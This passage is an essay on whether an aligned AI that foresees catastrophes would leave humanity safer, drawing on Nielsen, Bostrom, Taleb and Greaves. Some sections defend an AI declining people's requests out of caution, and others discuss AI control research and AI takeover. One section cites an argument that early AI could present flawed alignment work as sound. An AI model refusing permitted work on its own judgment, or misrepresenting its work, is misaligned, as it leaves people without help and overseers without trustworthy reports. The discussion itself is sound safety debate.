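The later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, analyses four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in another, humanity bans the research. A commentary called *Defending Alignment* defends a third, in which people give AI human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer, in part, that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. An AI with conflicting goals isn't aligned, so this part of the exchange doesn't help us estimate how often an aligned AI would fail.

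### Failing at harder things

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post, gives a different reason why more capable agents can remain dangerous. It distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things, and argues that people acquire practical skill, and most theoretical knowledge, by trying things and recording what happened. An agent attempting something radically new has no such records to learn from. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes on old tasks, but it also takes on harder ones, and harder tasks always remain. Because of this "incompetence gap", it keeps failing at the limit of its abilities.

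A builder's career might follow the same pattern. She may move from building sheds to building dams while one in every hundred of her projects continues to fail. She has become much more skilled, but her failures are more dangerous because a collapsed dam can flood a town.

One reader took the post to mean that superintelligence would be less dangerous than people fear, because it would bungle its plans. The author replied that it would be more dangerous. A superintelligence could overpower people deliberately if it wanted to, and it could also kill them by accident in some experiment with very advanced physics. The second danger applies to an aligned AI as well. People may be no better than the AI at foreseeing such an accident, but the accident still counts fully against the world with the AI, because without the AI nobody could have attempted the experiment.

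The author accepts that factual knowledge reduces the number of failures needed to learn a skill, and readers of the post think the reduction could be very large. One suggests that existing data may already contain most of the know-how for many things nobody has tried. Another expects that an AI above some extreme level of intelligence would make almost no mistakes, because it would learn from simulations. A simulation can consist of millions of identical parts that obey the same rules, so the AI would need relatively little data to get the rules right. It could then use a model of atoms to simulate molecules, a model of molecules to simulate cells, and continue up to whole societies. This may work for many engineering problems, but it works much less well for chaotic systems like those Heninger and Johnson discuss, which are hard to forecast even if the rules are right.

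The second reader makes an exception for simulating a smarter superintelligence, which a superintelligence can't do without in effect building it. The reader expects a wise AI to understand this and wait, since a delay of a thousand years loses very little in a universe that may last a trillion.

Less capable AIs might not be so careful. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that early human-level AI may fail to solve the alignment problems of stronger AI while convincing people that it has. The problem is too hard to check, so the work looks right when it isn't. An AI with good intentions could make this mistake, and it might well be asked to do the work. Even if it were far better than people at predicting epidemics or wars, an honest error in designing a safe successor could be fatal.

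The incompetence-gap argument is weak where it infers that an AI able to attempt dangerous things will attempt them. An aligned AI could limit itself to experiments that are reversible or small. The post's author agrees that an AI aware of its fallibility might become reluctant to do some of what people ask. If it did, people would lose some of the benefits of its extra ability, but they would also avoid many of the accidents.

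Caution of this kind protects against the dangers an agent has thought of, so an AI's restraint at the frontier will help only as far as the AI can tell where the frontier is. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. Eight years later, the Castle Bravo blast was larger than expected because the bomb's designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in it, would be inert. They had not worried about lithium-7 as the physicists had about nitrogen, because they thought they already knew how it would behave.

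### The vulnerable world

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that even an aligned superintelligence that made no mistakes would speed up the discovery of destructive technologies, which people could then use. He calls the worst of these "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill most of it.

Bostrom set out a similar idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis, in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity doesn't seem to have drawn one yet, but it can't un-invent a technology once it has.

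The formal version, which Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes in full, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

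- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but Nielsen points out that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The main obstacle for a small group trying to build a bomb today is getting the nuclear material, and nobody in 1930 had any particular reason to expect that obstacle.

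Nielsen thinks that understanding makes simple recipes for ruin easier to find, so the fact that none has happened by chance doesn't show that they are impossible. Random events have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the chemistry or biology can search directly for the dangerous ones. A superintelligence would have far more of that understanding.

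None of this shows that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom treats it as an open question, and Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the default condition. In more recent work, Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't end humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it would have taken a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now makes world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost.

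### Faster discovery and slower defence

People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and Nielsen agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He worries that a superintelligence might find unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while many defences require laws, inspections and international agreements that institutions are slow to put in place. He describes the curves he draws to illustrate this as heuristic and gives no estimate of how many dangerous technologies remain undiscovered.

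A simple calculation helps show when faster discovery is worse. Suppose there are five recipes for ruin. Each stays open for some number of years, during which people know about it but have no good defence. In each of those years, there is a 1% chance that somebody uses it.

| World | Recipes found | Years each stays open | Chance that somebody uses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI, one found every 20 years | 5 | 10 | 39% |
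| With the AI, one found every 2 years | 5 | 10 | 39% |
| With the AI, and defences twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 22% |
| Without the AI, if people would only ever find one | 1 | 10 | 10% |

If people would eventually find all five recipes anyway, finding them faster brings the danger forward without changing its total size. An AI that also speeds up defence then makes the world safer, even if it speeds up discovery much more. This result counts against Nielsen's argument, but it would change if institutions could handle only one or two recipes at a time. If each recipe stayed open for twenty years because several arrived at once, the chance of disaster would rise to 63%.

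The comparison also changes if people would never have found most of the recipes on their own. In that case the AI more than doubles the risk, even though it halves the time each recipe stays open. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture supports the view that people would find them eventually. Nielsen argues instead that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will invent almost none of them, so it matters which ones they look for. Nobody has good evidence on whether people would eventually find recipes for ruin in particular, and the answer changes the table more than a twofold improvement in defence does.

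People can protect themselves from a dangerous technology without controlling the technology itself. Nielsen gives the example of fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, including on better materials, building codes, and ways of detecting and responding to fires. An aligned AI could help people make similar changes against engineered diseases, for instance by designing better ways to clean the air in buildings, but these would only help once people installed them.

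Nielsen's criticism of alignment research follows from this concern with speed. He grants that alignment reduces some risks, but he thinks it also makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, which brings superintelligence closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. This is a reason to worry that alignment research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. It doesn't show that an aligned superintelligence would be worse than an unaligned one, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it would be.

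### Could an aligned AI refuse?

A reader who discussed Nielsen's essay on LessWrong suggested that an aligned AI could foresee these dangers and decline to develop the technologies. Its makers could give it a principle such as not developing anything that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader pointed out that people have often seen such dangers early. Physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission. Biologists have already warned that the immune system might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists who were working towards mirror life have publicly given it up.

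If people can do this, a superintelligence should be able to do it better, but the examples involve dangers that somebody foresaw. The inventors of leaded petrol, asbestos products and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer) meant to help people, and the harm became clear only after the products were in wide use. An AI that refused only the technologies it recognized as dangerous would still develop the ones whose dangers it missed. The original objection is about these cases, even if there are few of them.

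Refusing also has a drawback, because the same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine as well as to nuclear weapons. Researchers working on gene therapies have to learn how to keep the immune system from attacking the modified viruses they use, and that knowledge could help somebody design a pandemic. An AI that refused all such research would give up many of the cures that make it worth building. One that allowed some of it would have to predict what people would do with each discovery, which is harder than predicting the discovery itself.

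Foreseeing a technology's dangers can even encourage people to build it. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, later urged the American government to work on it because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Nielsen says early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to start what became leading AI companies. In both cases, people saw the danger and built the technology anyway, partly because they expected others to build it or wanted the power for themselves.

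The largest assumption in the LessWrong reply is that no other developer would do what the aligned AI refuses to do. Suppose ten developers each have a superintelligence, and each has a 95% chance of refusing to produce a certain weapon. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is about 60%. Nielsen thinks that armed forces and some open-source groups are unlikely to accept the same limits as consumer products. Removing the limits may also be cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an openly available language model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

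For this reason Nielsen calls alignment "an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation". Unless one organization with an aligned superintelligence gains total dominance, he expects others to build superintelligences with conflicting aims. Some readers of his essay see this dominance as part of the solution, since an aligned superintelligence could protect people more reliably than human institutions. Others reply that governments would resist anything that threatened to replace them. Intermediate proposals include an AI that only gives advice, or one that leaves existing institutions alone and acts only to prevent existential disasters.

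In Bostrom's own discussion, much stronger policing and global governance would protect against many black balls but could also support a tyranny. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often exaggerate his position. He says that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, not that the world needs it now. He also says that the general case for it is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable.

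If an AI did the policing, its goals would matter even more. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) agrees with Nielsen that alignment isn't enough, and asks which humans the AI would be aligned with, since people's values and interests conflict. An AI that served one faction could help it destroy another. Even an AI that tried to serve everybody would need enormous power to stop every other developer, and its errors could then be catastrophic. Using an AI this way to prevent the disasters that worry Nielsen would make the late, large failure that Cappelen and colleagues describe more dangerous.

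## The view that any risk of ruin is too much

The calculations so far have treated extinction as a very large loss that enough good elsewhere could outweigh. Some people reject this and hold that nobody should trade a chance of ruin against ordinary benefits, and that anyone who wants to introduce such a risk must first show that doing so is safe. On this view, an aligned AI could be unacceptable even if it foresaw dangers much better than people do.

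### Ruin and ordinary loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors set out a strict version of this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They propose that if there is reason to suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people who propose the action bear the burden of proof. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2023), Taleb gave the example of an airline that admits it is unsure of its pilot's skills. He said a sensible passenger would stay off the plane without waiting for evidence that the pilot is bad.

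Taleb and colleagues apply this strict rule only to ruin that can spread through a whole system, because it would forbid nearly everything if it covered every kind of harm. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but if he loses all of it, he can no longer play. They argue that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because the smaller disaster still leaves a future. On their account, the harm grows towards infinity as the destruction approaches 100%. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

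The condition that harm must be able to spread excludes many familiar dangers. Taleb told Ferriss that if he drowned in his swimming pool, his neighbour would be no more likely to drown, but if he died of COVID, his neighbour would be more likely to die of it too. Drownings have thin tails, so no single event can make up much of the total, while pandemics have fat tails, so one can do more harm than all the others combined. Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for modest amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread. Many scientists dispute their view of the crops, but one can reject that view and still accept the distinction between local and spreading harm.

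### From crops to AI

The 2014 paper never mentions AI, and later remarks by two of its authors are about dangers other than a well-meaning AI with imperfect foresight. Two of Taleb's remarks were warnings to investors. In the Ferriss interview, he used a language-model startup as an example of a company that people buy mainly to resell. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he warned that the rise in AI shares was fragile and that software companies might go bankrupt.

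His co-author, the philosopher Rupert Read, comes closer to the subject in the summary of a talk called *What is to be done?* Read doubts that people will ever create a genuine machine superintelligence, but he thinks "Stupid AI" could destroy humanity or greatly diminish it, for instance by spreading disinformation or making accidental nuclear war more likely. He considers it insane to leave AI largely unregulated. However, he describes Stupid AI as intrinsically unaligned, so we can't infer from his warning what he would think of an aligned AI.

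The legal scholar Tokson (2024) applies precautionary reasoning more directly to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, even when nobody can calculate the risks precisely, and uses this rule to defend safety requirements for developers. Much of the danger he describes comes from AI that doesn't share human goals.

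Taleb and colleagues' criteria seem to fit the AI in the original objection. It would be new, engineers would have designed it from the top down, and its mistakes could affect the whole world at once. An aligned AI that scheduled operations in a single hospital would not meet the criteria, since its worst mistake would affect only that hospital.

### How small risks add up

The main argument for treating ruin separately is that small risks of it accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

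**(1 − *p*)^*n***

The table counts each year as one exposure.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |

Taleb and colleagues direct this argument against people who defend a risk on the grounds that they will take it only once. If a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin seems reasonable today, it will seem just as reasonable next time, and anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually lose everything. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

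That conclusion is too strong for somebody who keeps track of the total risk. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), a blog post about experiments that might destroy the world, suggested a way to do this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose all future science is worth a 10% risk of destroying the world, physics is a tenth of that science, and the collider will supply a hundredth of the physics. Running the collider is then acceptable if its risk is below one in 10,000. Another reader objected that a hundredth of the knowledge need not have a hundredth of the value. But if every project kept to its share, the total risk from science would stay at about 10%, however many projects there were. Taleb and colleagues would certainly refuse a 10% risk, but they couldn't object that it grows without limit.

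A limit on total risk is harder to keep when the risk comes in many small steps. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that each slightly more advanced AI system may add too little risk to trigger a precautionary rule, although the whole series adds a lot. Suppose the rule forbids any decision with more than a 1% chance of ruin, and developers release 200 systems that each add 0.05%. The rule permits every release, yet together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. If the series counted as a single decision, the rule would forbid it. Vredenburgh objects that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge each release or the whole series, and she expects politicians to judge each release separately.

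### Why a good record proves little

An AI could have decades of good results before it missed anything fatal. Suppose it saves 100,000 lives a year but has a 0.1% yearly chance of missing a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, and that people would have stopped this catastrophe if they hadn't come to rely on the AI. The AI has a 95% chance of going its first fifty years without such a miss, in which case it would have saved five million lives with no disasters. But the expected deaths from such a miss are eight million in the first year alone, eighty times the number of lives the AI saves that year.

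The record is misleading because nearly all the expected harm is in one event that hasn't happened. Like the crash record of driverless cars, it is a good guide only to harms that happen often enough to be counted. Fifty years without an extinction make a yearly risk of 10% very implausible, since humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of lasting that long. But those years barely help us tell a yearly risk of 0.1% from zero. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the financial system before 2008. Markets had been stable since the 1980s, so people who relied on the statistics thought the system was safe. Meanwhile, banks were becoming so dependent on one another that one failure could bring down many.

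### When both options carry a risk of ruin

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles fail because they forbid too much. Acting, regulating and doing nothing all create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids all three and, as he puts it, "leads in no direction at all". Strict rules for new medicines, for example, keep some dangerous drugs off the market but also delay some that would save lives. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they usually look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, for instance, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

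Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This answers most of his examples. Delaying a medicine can kill many patients, but it can't end humanity, so if only the new technology could do that, their principle clearly forbids the technology. They treat hunger the same way. They say that defending modified crops by warning of famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, especially when there are safer ways to feed people. By their figures, the United States could feed two-thirds of a billion people with the maize it turns into fuel.

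But one reason to build an AI that foresees catastrophes is to lower the risk of ruin. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity without the AI, the principle rules out both building the AI and going without it. Calling the harm infinite adds a second problem, because a 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected loss as a 99% chance. Taleb and colleagues also assume that the possible gains are finite. But if losing humanity's whole future is an infinite loss, making that loss less likely is an infinite gain.

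Sunstein has since given a more sympathetic account of precaution against catastrophe. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers maximin, the rule that Tokson recommends, for cases where people can't assign probabilities. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Sunstein thinks AI might be a case for maximin, but he warns that removing the worst outcome can also remove large benefits or create new risks. If extinction is possible with or without the AI, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin doesn't favor either.

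The obvious fix is to choose the option least likely to end in ruin. A commenter on *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post from 2010, recommended this for cases where every option, including doing nothing, could end in extinction. Under this rule, repeated exposure to risk can be a reason to build the AI. At the invented yearly risks of 0.2% without the AI and 0.04% with it, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is 14% without the AI and 67% with it. Building it therefore improves the odds unless the launch itself carries a risk of about 80% or more.

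In *Should We Ban Physics?*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks a similar question about policies on experiments. Marie Curie died from the radiation of substances she had learned to isolate, and he thinks she could have avoided this only by being too scared to go near anything new. A ban on physics would have saved her, but it would also have prevented radiation therapy and the Industrial Revolution. The harder case is an experiment that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines all the intelligent species that might arise in universes with different laws of physics. Some experiment freely. Others ban anything new until they have made themselves intelligent enough to reason without errors, though while they wait they could still die of something they would have learned to prevent. He asks which policy would let more species survive in the long run and finds no clear answer.

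Taleb also compared risks when the alternative was dangerous. He told Ferriss that he was hesitant about COVID vaccines at first, but that one has to compare the vaccine with the disease, which worried him much more. That comparison was easier than one involving AI would be. A vaccine's side effects don't spread between people, so its risk is thin-tailed, while the disease's is fat-tailed. With a powerful AI, the risks of having it and of going without it might both be fat-tailed.

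### The argument from humanity's survival

Defenders of the principle can answer that natural risks and new technologies have very different track records. Life on Earth has survived three billion years of natural variation, which Taleb and colleagues treat as strong evidence that natural risks are small, while a new technology has no such record. The natural record can even help to show that a new experiment is safe. Cosmic rays, for example, have long produced collisions as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider, though not exactly the same, whereas superintelligence has no natural precedent.

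For natural dangers, this is a good answer. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events had a one-in-100,000 chance of wiping it out each year, it would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is probably lower. Our survival is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because any species that can check its own record must have survived. But the fossil record of other species also suggests a low risk, since major mass extinctions have come millions of years apart. An AI that added even a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction would therefore be a very bad protection against asteroids.

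The answer is much weaker for dangers that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. By the same 5% standard, 81 years of survival rule out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3.6%. If the risk had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of getting this far. The record for engineered pathogens is even shorter. Estimates of these risks vary widely, and the survival record is too short to show that they are small, so today's world is itself largely untested.

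Taleb and colleagues have another reason not to add an AI to that world. They think the safest way to deal with an existing danger is usually to remove its cause or put up barriers to its spread, because adding something new tends to have effects that nobody foresaw. Their examples include thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. On this reasoning, people should dismantle nuclear weapons and close dangerous laboratories before they build a superintelligence to watch over them.

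Where people can remove the cause, this is good advice, and it might make the AI unnecessary. But they can't remove the knowledge of how to make a weapon, and governments that could disarm may refuse to. So the safety of a world without the AI depends on the measures people would actually take.

### Burdens of proof and ways back

People who reject the absolute rule can still place part of the burden of proof on developers. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends placing that burden on firms against Sunstein's criticism, partly because it requires them to research the risks of their products. No developer could prove that an AI will never miss a catastrophe, but a regulator could demand evidence that the AI makes ruin less likely overall, and more evidence the further its mistakes could spread. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang,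 Low Bar*, similarly says that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

There is also a good reason to prefer reversible steps. If people don't launch the AI this year, they can still launch it next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. However, the background risk continues while they wait. With the same invented yearly risks and a launch risk of 5%, a year's delay improves humanity's chances only if safety research in that year brings the launch risk below about 4.85%. Even slow progress would be enough, but if research stalled, further waiting would reduce humanity's chances.

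People could also launch the AI in stages. Taleb and colleagues favour small changes whose failures stay local, because the rest of the system can learn from them. An AI might begin by advising one country on epidemics, with human experts still doing the same work, and take on more only after people had checked its warnings against events. This would expose many ordinary mistakes with little harm. It would be less useful for catching a mistake that does harm only when the AI acts everywhere, since a small trial couldn't produce that harm. A staged launch could also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should, for instance if the human experts retire and nobody replaces them.

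## The view that the two worlds cannot be compared

The arguments so far all depend on some idea of how dangerous the world would be with the AI and without it. Even a rule against risking ruin can't help us choose between two risky options unless we can tell which risk is smaller. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell this for choices with such large and distant effects. They think we lack grounds for calling either world safer, which is different from thinking the two are equally safe.

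### Chance effects and conflicting reasons

The philosopher James Lenman gave the problem its usual name in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks the theory that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize his argument. Many acts affect which people come to exist, and those people affect who exists after them, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If rightness depended on all of these consequences, we could hardly say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. We obviously can say so, and Lenman therefore concludes that the theory is false.

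He is criticizing a moral theory, but the same ignorance seems to affect any comparison between a world with an AI and a world without one. Launching the AI would change who meets whom all over the world, and somebody born as a result might start a nuclear war in 2090.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, agrees that such effects don't fade over time. They don't actually cancel out, either. If ten thousand independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and the distance grows with the number of effects. But she thinks they do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so we should give the two stories the same probability, and they drop out of the comparison.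 The possible birth of the person who starts a war in 2090 drops out too, since refusing to launch the AI could just as easily lead to it.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the colours of the covers. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some narrower version must be true because without one nobody could draw conclusions from a medical trial.

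She calls cases like the old lady's simple. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think the unforeseen consequences of one option would be systematically better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children from malaria, but they also affect the size of the population for generations, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't require us to treat them as equally strong.

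Whether to build an aligned AI is mostly a complex case. The AI might lower the risk of catastrophe by foreseeing dangers that people miss, and it might also raise it by speeding up the discovery of new weapons. There is no equally plausible story in which refusing to build the AI speeds up the discovery of weapons. Greaves counts large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, as complex. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, even the chance effects on who is born might not cancel out.

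### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People deciding whether to build a powerful AI can't list all the possible outcomes, as a gambler at a roulette table can without knowing which one will happen. A list of threats to humanity drawn up in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and today's list probably has gaps too.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) includes a mathematical model of someone who knows that her list of possible explanations of the world is incomplete. If she knew which explanations were missing, she could give each a small probability and calculate as usual, but she knows only that some are missing.

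DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this condition, which he calls unawareness, often makes it impossible to say which of two acts has better consequences overall. Some outcomes have never occurred to us, and those that have are often too vaguely described to evaluate. For instance, "the AI prevents a war" could mean that it advises diplomats or that it disarms every army on Earth, and the dangers would be very different.

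We could put everything we haven't thought of into a catch-all category, but we would still need a figure for it. DiGiovanni thinks the outcomes we know about are a poor guide to the rest, because we tend to notice possibilities that interest us, come up among our friends, or favour what we already want to do. Finding a new danger in a plan should perhaps make us worry more about the dangers we haven't found, but how much more is very unclear.

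DiGiovanni (2026) summarized the argument in a post also called *Cluelessness*. A reader replied that this was good news, because if we discover which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that nobody knows their net effect.

In his longest example, DiGiovanni considers research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He divides the future into four possibilities: AIs with bad goals take over, relatively benevolent people end up in charge, relatively malevolent people do, or something else happens. For each, he guesses a range for its value and a range for how much the research changes its probability. With one set of figures from these ranges, the research has a net value of +0.0058. If he lowers only the value of the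 future run by benevolent people, from 2 to 0.2, the result is −0.0122. In another pair of calculations, the sign changes when the research makes an AI takeover half a percentage point more likely instead of half a point less likely. The research could make a takeover more likely if it made AI companies complacent.

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers. They show how easily an estimate can change sign, but they aren't evidence that the true uncertainty is as wide as his ranges.

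DiGiovanni is also asking which act is better for everyone, everywhere, for all time, including any alien civilizations that people or AIs might one day meet. That is a much larger question than which world is safer. To compare the risk of catastrophe over the next century, we don't need to know whether benevolent people would run the distant future better than AIs would, so the change from 2 to 0.2 no longer matters. But we still need to know whether trying to prevent a disaster would make it more likely. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement if they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Nobody has that understanding or record for launching a superintelligence, even if we look only a century ahead.

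### Two ranges and no ranking

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, we can use a range. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% with the AI, and from 0.05% to 0.5% without it.

| World | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 0.01% to 1% | 99% to 37% |
| Without the AI | 0.05% to 0.5% | 95% to 61% |

These figures are invented, but the range for the AI is easy to reach. If the baseline risk is 0.2%, an AI that cuts the miss rate twentyfold without adding threats lowers the risk to 0.01%. An AI that halves the miss rate but multiplies the number of threats by ten raises the risk to 1%.

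Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it does better under every way of assigning probabilities that the evidence allows. Neither world passes this test. For any baseline in the range, the AI makes the world safer if the risk with the AI is 0.01% and more dangerous if that risk is 1%.

Being incomparable is different from being tied. If the two worlds were equally safe, a slight improvement to the AI would make the AI world the better choice. But if engineers cut the AI's risk by a tenth, to a range of 0.009% to 0.9%, the two worlds still could not be ranked. If we knew nothing about how the two risks were related, the top of the AI's range would have to fall below 0.05%, a twentyfold improvement, before the AI world was safer whichever values in the two ranges were correct.

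Greaves considers three rules for acting on ranges like these. A liberal rule forbids an option only if another does better under every probability in the range, so it permits both building the AI and not building it. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another does better under even one of the probabilities, so it forbids both, even though people have to do one or the other. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is permitted. She finds this third rule the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable, if the discomfort has a rational basis.

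Overlapping ranges don't always prevent a ranking, however. Suppose we knew that the AI would halve the baseline risk, whatever that risk was. The range would be 0.025% to 0.25% with the AI and 0.05% to 0.5% without it. These ranges overlap, but the world with the AI is safer in every case. Greaves points out in a footnote that we can tell which of two acts is better from the difference in their value, without estimating the total value of each. Much of what we don't know about asteroids or volcanoes, for example, is the same in both worlds and doesn't affect the comparison. The case for calling the worlds incomparable therefore depends mainly on dangers that the AI would create or remove, and it is strongest for those that could not arise without the AI.

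### Are the probabilities good enough for governments?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticize risk estimates on more practical grounds in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, but they argue that existing estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no good basis, so governments can't use them to justify costly policies.

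To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can start from similar past events. Car insurers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers' records they use. But no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. A forecaster can also use a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often one happens by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

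That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave a figure of 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.12% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

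Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whose judgement to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet with a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster would score better.

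A reader of their essay added that AI has no clean "no-mitigation baseline". We can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to divert them. For climate change, we can roughly separate business as usual from efforts to cut emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable simply because customers want products that do as they are told. So it is unclear what the risk from AI "without safety work" would mean. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single figure for the danger of AI. It matters less when deciding whether to build a particular AI, because that decision requires an estimate of the risk with the precautions its developers would actually take. We must then compare that estimate with a world without the AI, which is hard to describe for other reasons.

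The same criticism applies to parts of the baseline, such as the risk of engineered pandemics. A government that ignored every probability not based on a good record would have to ignore some of the main dangers an AI might prevent.

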